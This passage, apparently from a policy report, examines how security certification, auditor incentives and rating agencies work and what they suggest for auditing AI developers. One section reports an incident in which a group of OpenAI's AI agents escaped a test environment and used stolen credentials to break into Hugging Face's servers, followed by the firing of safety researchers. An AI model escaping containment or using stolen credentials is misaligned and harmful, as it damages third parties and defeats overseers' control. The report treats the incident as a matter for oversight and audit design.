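| FedRAMP | US agencies that buy cloud services | Accredited assessors, followed by a government review |
| CMMC | The Pentagon | The contractor, an accredited firm or the government, depending on the level |
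| Cyber Essentials | The UK government and some large customers | Licensed certification bodies |

In all five schemes the assessed company pays for the outside assessor. Government staff carry out only the highest level of CMMC assessment.

### SOC 2: a report for customers

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. No general law requires a report. An employer asks for one before sending applicants' data to Sifter, and Sifter can then show the same report to its next customer.

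A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. Suppose Sifter has a rule that it closes the accounts of departing staff within a day. For Type I, the accountant reads the rule and confirms that a process exists. For Type II, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during the year and compare the date each person left with the date Sifter closed their account. Only the second test would show that Sifter often misses the deadline.

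Many companies now use software to collect the evidence and draft the documents, which makes a report faster and cheaper to get. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of supplying customers with near-identical reports whose conclusions had been drafted before any auditor looked at the evidence. Delve denied this, saying that it only provides a platform and templates, as its competitors do, and that independent auditors reach their own conclusions and issue the reports.

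A customer would have had trouble telling whether the accusation was true, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence and few readers can compare fifty of them and notice the same sentences. The confidentiality also makes it hard to study whether companies with a report suffer fewer breaches.

SOC 2 is already spreading to AI. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, according to Desai. The offering includes technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. These tests would catch some faults that a yearly review of documents would miss.

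### PCI DSS and the Target breach

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. The card networks impose it by contract, through the banks that process merchants' payments. A merchant that refuses to comply risks fines or losing the ability to take cards, so the networks could create a market for assessors without a statute. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

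Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, criminals used a login they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into Target's network and put software on its tills that copied card data from memory. They took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security tools had raised alarms, but the company did not act on them in time.

Two banks sued Target and the security firm Trustwave, alleging that Trustwave had assessed Target's systems and failed to find or report weaknesses in them. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to the firm and that it had not monitored Target's network. The banks dropped their claims against Trustwave within days, so no court decided in this case whether an assessor is liable to people harmed by a faulty assessment.

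The breach does not prove the assessment was careless. An assessor could have confirmed in September that Target had a working alarm system, and staff could still have ignored an alarm in November. But the card industry has sometimes defended its standard in a way that no evidence could contradict. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Investigators who arrive after a breach will nearly always find some unmet requirement, and they rarely look as hard at companies that have not been breached.

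### FedRAMP: from documents to automated evidence

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for US government agencies. A provider pays an accredited assessor to test its service, and the government then reviews the results. Other agencies can reuse the authorisation instead of starting again. Traditionally, providers also had to find an agency to sponsor them, and completed applications then waited in a long queue for the government's final review.

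In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a reform called 20x. Providers on the new route show that they meet a set of security indicators, using data drawn automatically from their systems where possible, instead of describing each control in long documents. The first pilot covered low-risk services and did not require a sponsor. A second, for moderate-risk services, continued into 2026. FedRAMP also sped up its older route and granted more than 100 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before.

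Faster approval helps providers and agencies, but it is not evidence of better security. Automated checks suit some controls much better than others. Software can confirm every hour that all stored files are encrypted, but it cannot check whether a manager would act on a warning, which was the problem at Target. Similarly, software at Lodestar, a hypothetical developer of frontier models, could confirm that a safety test took place before each release, but a person would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

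### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting its contractors' word

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began because self-assessment had failed. Many defence contractors hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is too sensitive to publish, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. Since about 2017, these contractors have had to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains that for eight years the government mostly relied on contractors to report whether they met these requirements.

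Audits suggested that this was not working. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were applying the requirements inconsistently, and a review in 2022 found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. The second result may be less serious than it sounds, because the number of violators is a poor measure of how badly they were protected. If a contractor had a 98% chance of meeting each of 110 requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only 11% of the time, and ten such contractors would all miss at least one requirement about a third of the time.

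MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle allegations of false cybersecurity claims. The Justice Department said the company had reported a score of 104 out of 110, and that a consultant later put the score at minus 142. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a separate case for $875,000. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that the government did not have to show that anyone had stolen data, because the liability came from the false certification.

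### Three levels and four phases

CMMC added few new security requirements. Its purpose was to check the old ones, more strictly for more sensitive information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

- At Level 1, contractors with basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
- At Level 2, contractors with controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements. Some may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an accredited outside firm every three years.
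- At Level 3, contractors with the most critical information must meet 24 further requirements, and a government team assesses them.

Each year, a senior company official must also affirm that the company still complies. An outside assessor at Level 2 reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. Before assessment firms can start work, they must pass a Level 2 assessment by the government.

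The Pentagon planned to introduce its requirements in four phases. Self-assessments became a condition of contracts on 10 November 2025. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required certificates from outside assessors for many contracts. Level 3 assessments would have followed in 2027 and full coverage in 2028. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and all later ones. Self-assessment is still compulsory, and government teams carry out some checks.

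### Were there too few assessors?

By December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, while the Pentagon had about 200,000 contractors. Most of those contractors would not have needed an outside assessment. If 60,000 did, the firms would have had to complete 20,000 assessments a year, or about 217 each, because certificates last three years. If each assessment took a team of three, the 633 assessors could have formed 211 teams, and each team would have had to finish almost two assessments a week.

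GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), experts said the scheme needed thousands of assessors instead of about 100, to shorten waits and lower fees. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" when she announced the suspension, according to MeriTalk's *cmmc pause divides cyber experts on compliance future*.

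Summit 7's *Weekly CUI Hotline Q&A* (2026) disputes this, arguing that assessors had never come close to using their full capacity and that contractors had obtained about 1,500 fewer Level 2 certificates than the industry could have handled. Summit 7 sells services to contractors preparing for CMMC, so it has an interest in the scheme's survival.

Both sides could be right, but about different dates. An assessment firm has to hire and train people before a deadline, but a contractor has good reason to wait until just before it, especially if the government might change its mind. Assessors therefore sit idle at first and face a queue later. The contractors who waited ended up saving money, which will make it harder to persuade anyone to prepare early next time.

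### What the certificate cost

According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that a first Level 2 cybersecurity certificate would cost a small defense supplier about $102,000. Only about $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover document preparation and staff time.

These estimates assume that Pinion already meets the 110 requirements. If it doesn't, it may have to buy encryption, new login tools or a separate network. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) puts these costs at $148,200 in the first year for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. The US Small Business Administration, which opposed the scheme, estimated a total of about $594,000. The assessor's $31,000 would be about 5% of that total.

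Critics often blamed certification for the cost of the security work as well as the cost of the assessment. For example, Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) gives the agency's figure of $600,000 as the possible cost of a third-party assessment. Most of that money would have paid for security that contractors had already promised. A company that skipped this work has to pay for it when an outside assessor checks, so the company sees the expense as a cost of the assessment.

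Small firms still had good reason to complain, because an assessment costs them a larger share of their sales. The Pentagon's highest estimate for any assessment was about $118,000, so a large contractor would pay little more than Pinion. Spread over three years, $102,000 is 1.7% of sales for a company that sells $2 million a year, and about 0.003% for one that sells $1 billion. A newcomer may also have to pay before it wins its first contract. Some large contractors also demanded Level 2 from suppliers that did not handle sensitive information, in case they did so later.

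### After the suspension

The Pentagon asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said more than half supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Internal summaries of 997 responses complicate the case for the pause. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which describes reporting by Federal News Network, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over which information needed protection, and some also mentioned assessors' fees.

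Davies also makes a more basic objection, that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes one moment and attackers keep changing their methods. She adds that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor. These are good reasons to test more often and more widely, but weaker reasons to return to self-assessment, which also describes one moment and lacks an independent check.

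Fuentes and colleagues warn that the pause increases contractors' legal risk. An executive who signs a false affirmation, even recklessly, can expose the company to triple damages under the False Claims Act, and employees who report the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. An outside assessment would have given the company some evidence that it had been careful. Assessors had also reportedly been finding breaches of export rules that contractors did not know about.

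Some contractors want certificates despite the pause in Phase 2 of CMMC. Redspin, which sells CMMC services, surveyed contractors after the pause and found that most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than average. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026).

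Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing CMMC outlined possible short- and medium-term steps in late October, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, and a narrower version of the suspended phase. By the end of that month, the Pentagon had not approved any of them or set a new date. The suspension also came before the scheme could produce much evidence on whether certified contractors suffer fewer thefts.

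### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, requires much less. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. The cheapest certificate costs a little over £300, about 1% of what Pinion would pay its assessor. Suppliers need a certificate for some government contracts.

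Unlike its American counterparts, Cyber Essentials has a published figure on outcomes. The UK government says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, which is a very large effect for a questionnaire if taken at face value.

Selection probably explains part of the gap in insurance claims between certified and uncertified companies. A company that volunteers for a security certificate is likely to have managers who already care about security. Suppose careful companies make a claim in 2% of years and careless ones in 10%, and that half of uncertified companies are careful and half are careless. Uncertified companies would then make a claim in 6% of years on average. If only careful companies got certified and the certificate changed nothing, certified companies would still make 67% fewer claims.

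However, selection of that size would not explain the whole gap. A 92% reduction from 6% would leave a rate of about 0.5%, so certification would still have to cut careful companies' claims by about three-quarters. Nobody knows the true rates for the two kinds of company, and differences in size, industry or insurance cover could also affect the comparison. A better test would follow the same companies before and after certification, or compare suppliers that a new contract rule forced to certify with similar suppliers that narrowly fell outside the rule.

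Even so, the controls plausibly work, because many attackers use known flaws that an update already fixes. A company that installs updates promptly is safe from those attacks, whatever its motive.

### What this suggests for AI developers

In each of these schemes, the requirement came before the assessor industry. A buyer that could withhold something valuable, such as card payments or a defence contract, announced a requirement, and firms trained assessors to meet it. The Pentagon got 92 assessment firms this way before outside certificates became compulsory. Those firms also learned how risky the investment was. A firm deciding whether to train auditors for the 2028 Illinois audits has to consider that Congress could override the law, and it may prefer to reuse the accountants it already has.

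Reports tend to become cheap and shallow when the buyer only needs to have one on file. If an employer asks Sifter for "a SOC 2" but won't read it, Sifter has no reason to pay for a Type II report with a wide scope, and the accountant has no reason to look further. A low price can also reflect an openly narrow scope, as with Cyber Essentials, which covers only five technical controls. A buyer is worse off with a report that took a similar amount of work but appears to cover a whole company.

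Certification most likely improved security by making companies carry out specific measures that already had a good chance of stopping attacks. AI developers can take some similar measures, such as restricting who can copy a model's parameters, and an assessor could check these much as CMMC assessors check access to weapon drawings. But there is no equivalent of CMMC's 110 requirements for preventing a model from deceiving its users.

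The False Claims Act suggests a cheaper measure that could work alongside audits. MORSE's settlement cost it more than forty times the estimated price of a Level 2 certificate. A senior executive at Lodestar could be required to sign a yearly statement that the company had followed its safety framework. If a false statement carried similar penalties, and employees who exposed it were rewarded, Lodestar would have a reason to want a thorough auditor. Illinois already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million.

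## Can assessors stay honest when the assessed company pays them?

Some assessors stay honest when the assessed company pays them, but the arrangement rewards those who don't. In the Indian state of Gujarat, an experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors cut false passes by about 80%. Most AI audits still use the system that failed there, in which the assessed company hires its own auditor. Frontier model evaluators also need developers to give them access, so a developer has influence even over an evaluator it doesn't pay.

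### Why companies pick lenient assessors

Suppose two auditors each offer to certify Sifter's software for $50,000. Sifter thinks the strict one has a 40% chance of finding a fault that would cost $500,000 to fix, and the lenient one a 10% chance. Including the fee, Sifter expects to spend $250,000 with the strict auditor and $100,000 with the lenient one. It can simply choose the auditor known for finding little, without bribing anyone or asking for a favourable report. The strict auditor then loses business until it relaxes its methods.

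Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, and an audit's customer is the assessed company, which may want a quick pass. The employers and job applicants who rely on the result have no say in who does the audit.

### How much a profit-seeking certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of a seller's product and then decides how much to reveal. In this model, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

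Suppose five companies sell hiring software worth $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 to an employer. Employers know these values but can't tell which product is which. The certifier passes everything except the worthless product. Employers will then pay $50,000 for a certified product, the average of the four, and nothing for an uncertified one. Each of the four companies would pay up to $50,000 for its certificate, so the certifier can earn up to $200,000.

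If the certifier published each product's exact value and charged everyone the same fee, it would earn much less. Even if employers still paid nothing for an uncertified product, no company would pay more for a certificate than its product was worth. The most the certifier could earn is $120,000, by charging a $40,000 fee that only the best three companies would pay. The vague certificate earns more because weak companies will pay to look average and strong ones must pay to avoid looking worthless.

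Real certificates often leave out detail. *Coarse Grades* points out that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. A vague certificate also weakens the incentive to improve. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier leads sellers to offer better goods, but not as good as they would offer if buyers were fully informed.

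Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. His result differs from the story about Sifter because buyers in his model know each certifier's policy. An employer who cannot tell a strict auditor from a lenient one cannot reward the strict one.

### When reputation is enough

The usual defence of paid assessors is that they need to protect their reputation. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars who discuss certifiers in theory tend to assert that this keeps certifiers reliable. But suppose a lenient report would win an auditor $1 million of further work, and exposure would cost it $10 million in lost business. The auditor could then expect to profit from leniency if the chance of exposure were below 10%.

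Reputation can keep auditors honest only if someone discovers the fault and traces it to the audit, and if the people who rely on audits can make companies avoid a discredited auditor. These conditions are hard to meet for Sifter, because its software's mistakes rarely come to light. A weak audit of Lodestar might go unnoticed for years if the danger it missed was rare.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 shows another weakness. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by approving misleading accounts. But Enron was a very important client to the partners who handled it. Andersen lost its reputation and nearly all its business, but too late to help Enron's investors.

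### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new way of hiring the auditors. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

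The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system, and the other had four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
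4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

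Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The researchers didn't test each change separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had some effect of its own.

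AI auditors would be harder to check than pollution auditors. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions a week later and compare the numbers, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

### Emissions tests and competition

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used data from 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State to examine whether competition makes assessors more lenient. Most stations were garages that also sold repairs and servicing. Because the price of a test was fixed, a garage could not attract drivers with a discount, but it could offer them an easy pass in the hope of getting their repair work.

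Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised an inspection station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that stations passed roughly one in 100 of the cars they should have failed. New stations, which had few regular customers, reacted more strongly than established ones.

The rivals' locations were not random, but two comparisons make other explanations less likely. Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was also largely confined to cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

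Competition between nearby garages explains only a small part of the cheating, though. Earlier studies cited by Bennett and colleagues estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. A garage with no rival within two blocks still wants its customers to come back. Limiting the number of AI auditors would therefore probably do little good if developers could still choose among them.

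### Do trust seals attract the wrong companies?

Untrustworthy companies may be especially keen to buy voluntary certification. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million websites using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

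TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were also measuring different things, since TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, a shopper who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled.

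A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy, although that is too few sites for a firm conclusion. Both certifiers charged the sites they certified, so payment alone does not explain the difference. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what they said about themselves. The extra work created a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

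### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

An auditor with no wish to please its client can still miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP paid, had certified the company's quality system. It announced its repeated factory visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

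PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the case is weak evidence that payment made the assessor lenient, and stronger evidence that assessors should make surprise visits. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make such visits or to test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers.

The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, which gave a first-party assessment the authority of the government. On the 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could cause the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The regulator approved the aircraft without fully understanding this software, partly because Boeing had withheld information. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

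### Which remedies would work?

The Gujarat experiment is the best argument for letting someone other than the assessed company choose the auditor. A regulator could draw Lodestar's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. Even if only three firms qualified, Lodestar could no longer reward the most lenient one by hiring it.

Changing who pays the auditors helps less if the company still chooses them. Auditors would compete to please Lodestar even if the money came from a central pool. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but only for losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers Lodestar for $50 million loses no more from a $5 billion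 disaster than from a $50 million one. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on these alternatives and do not recommend any of them yet.

Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but auditors can still hope that leniency will get them rehired. New York garages competed for repeat business by being lenient on vehicle tests, even though the price of a test was fixed.

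Compulsory rotation of auditors looks like a weak safeguard on this evidence. Gujarat already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. An auditor that has to leave one plant wants work from others, so it still benefits from being known as lenient. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it.

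Edelman suggests making certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care. This could deter careless work where victims can prove that a bad audit contributed to their harm. But a small evaluator could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and it might avoid judging the hardest questions for fear of being sued.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board after Enron to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Experience in Gujarat suggests that such a body must repeat some of the auditors' work. The state could already strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, but its officials did little to scrutinise the reports. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at plants outside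 the new system.

An inspector of AI auditors could rerun a sample of their tests if developers had to keep the exact version of the model the auditor tested. The inspector could also look for tests the auditor should have run but didn't. Combining assigned auditors with rerun tests has the most evidence behind it, but neither the Illinois law nor the accord requires either measure.

### Should governments do the audits themselves?

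A public auditor does not need to win Lodestar's business. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, safety claims were costly to verify, and the information was sensitive.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security, or test a model from the outside, under public oversight. Large jurisdictions such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

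The comparison describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well they do it. Public inspection can also fail. Gujarat introduced private auditors in 1996 because the state's own inspections were not enforcing its pollution limits. Governments may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and officials may favour a company for political reasons. Stein and colleagues' proposed division of labour is sensible because it reserves scarce public experts for the tests where a lenient private assessor could do the most damage.

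### Access can work like payment

An evaluator that refuses Lodestar's money can still depend on the company for access to its models. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Losing access could hurt a nonprofit that exists to study frontier models more than losing a fee would.

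Rules about shareholdings and fees do not solve this problem. A legal right of access would help, because the developer could not withdraw it after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

Evaluators need information from a developer's staff as well as access to its models. Documents may not record why a team dropped a test, but an engineer who was there can explain it. If engineers fear for their jobs, an evaluator may learn much less, even with full access to the model.

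### The dismissals at OpenAI

This issue became public in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

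Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

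OpenAI disputes this. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the researchers also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

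In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They worried that former colleagues no longer knew what they could safely share with outside experts.

The public cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, since a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. But the dismissals could make employees more cautious with evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who is unsure of the rules is safest saying nothing. Before work starts, a developer could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing with its evaluator on which staff may speak to the evaluator and what they may disclose.

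## Could AI systems and companies be rated as borrowers are?

Several organisations already grade AI companies on safety, usually without charging the companies or asking their permission. Credit rating became an industry because rules made borrowers need ratings, and those ratings can be tested against whether the borrower repaid. AI ratings don't yet have such rules or such a test. Ratings of business software like Sifter's could build up a comparable track record within a few years, but there are too few large AI developers for ratings of them to do the same.

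### How a rating differs from a certificate

If the pass mark for certifying hiring software is 60 out of 100, Sifter gains nothing by improving from 65 to 90, because employers see the same certificate either way. With a rating, Sifter could win customers by moving up a grade. The rater can also let buyers decide how safe a system must be, whereas a regulator has to decide that itself. The MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). An official who used grades under such a law would still have to choose the lowest acceptable grade.

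A company can also be rated without its consent. Lodestar has to apply for a certificate, but anyone can grade it from what it publishes. Edelman found that untrustworthy websites were especially likely to hold trust seals. Ratings avoid this problem because a rater can include companies that would never apply. However, the rater may not have access to confidential records, so a company that has good practices but publishes little can get a worse grade than it deserves.

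### How credit rating became an industry

IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) proposes credit rating as a model for AI. It reports that 36% of American corporate bonds defaulted in the panic of 1873. John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors in a printed manual, so his customers were the people who would lose money if he was wrong.

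Regulators then made the grades hard to avoid. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in recognised rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission based part of its capital rules for brokers on ratings from agencies it recognised. A company that wanted to sell bonds widely now needed a grade from one of those agencies, whether or not investors found the grade informative.

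In the early 1970s the agencies had also begun charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors, perhaps partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without buying it. Everyone could then see the grades for free, but the agencies were being paid by the companies they graded.

No rule creates this kind of demand for AI ratings. The Illinois law and the White House accord both require audits, but a developer can satisfy either without getting a rating.

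### What went wrong before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to grade them. Investors in the safest part of a bundle lost money only after the other investors had absorbed the first losses. Suppose a bundle holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the safest part loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

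Mortgages tend to fail together, though, because they all depend on house prices and jobs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing crash, and each mortgage has a 30% chance of failing in a crash and about a 3.7% chance otherwise. Each mortgage's overall chance of failing is still 5%, but the safest part now loses money about one time in 20. The agencies' models allowed for some of this, but far too little. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

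The agencies also had a reason not to examine securities more closely, because a bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, much as Sifter could choose a lenient auditor.

More competition may have made this worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave companies higher grades, and their grades predicted defaults less accurately. But Fitch did not gain share at random, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no link between its share and the level of ratings once they accounted for differences between industries. The evidence that new competitors lower standards is mixed, and it concerns company bonds, not the mortgage securities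 that failed.

Agencies now also rate debt that pays for data centres. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* compares enthusiasm for AI with confidence in structured finance in 2007, but notes that critics of AI investment are now openly pointing out the risks. A good credit rating for an AI company means its lenders will probably get their money back, but it is not evidence that the company's models are safe.

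### Scoring a company's cybersecurity from outside

Firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard grade companies' cybersecurity without entering their networks. They scan the internet for signs of neglect, such as out-of-date software, badly configured servers and traffic from infected machines. A bank can use the scores to monitor hundreds of suppliers between audits.

Externally visible signs of an organisation's security help to predict breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 258 such measurements and tested it on reported incidents. It correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. They built their own model, so this is only indirect evidence about the commercial scores. A 2022 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and BitSight also linked worse scores to more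 incidents, but BitSight sells the scores and so had an interest in the result.

Even a model that classifies 90% of companies correctly can be wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a year, and the model flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 that do not. Only about a third of the flagged companies have a breach. An insurer with 1,000 customers could still use the result, because fewer than 1% of the unflagged companies have a breach. A supplier that loses a contract because it was flagged has more reason to object, since it probably would not have had a breach.

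Some complaints are about errors. The scorer has to work out which internet addresses belong to which company, and may blame a hotel for a guest's infected laptop or a firm for a subsidiary it has sold. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce and a group of large companies published principles under which rated companies can see the data behind their score and challenge it. Raters of AI companies will need a similar procedure, especially if they grade companies that did not agree to be rated.

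### Why ratings of corporate conduct disagree

Investors can also buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which assess how companies treat the environment, their workers and society. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings is above 0.9.

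They divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope, or which subjects a rater covers, accounted for 38%. For example, one rater might include lobbying and another leave it out. Measurement accounted for 56%, because raters used different indicators for the same subject. To assess the treatment of workers, one might use staff turnover and another the number of lawsuits. Weight, or how much each subject counts towards the total, accounted for only 6%. They also found that a rater who liked a company overall tended to score it well on individual subjects.

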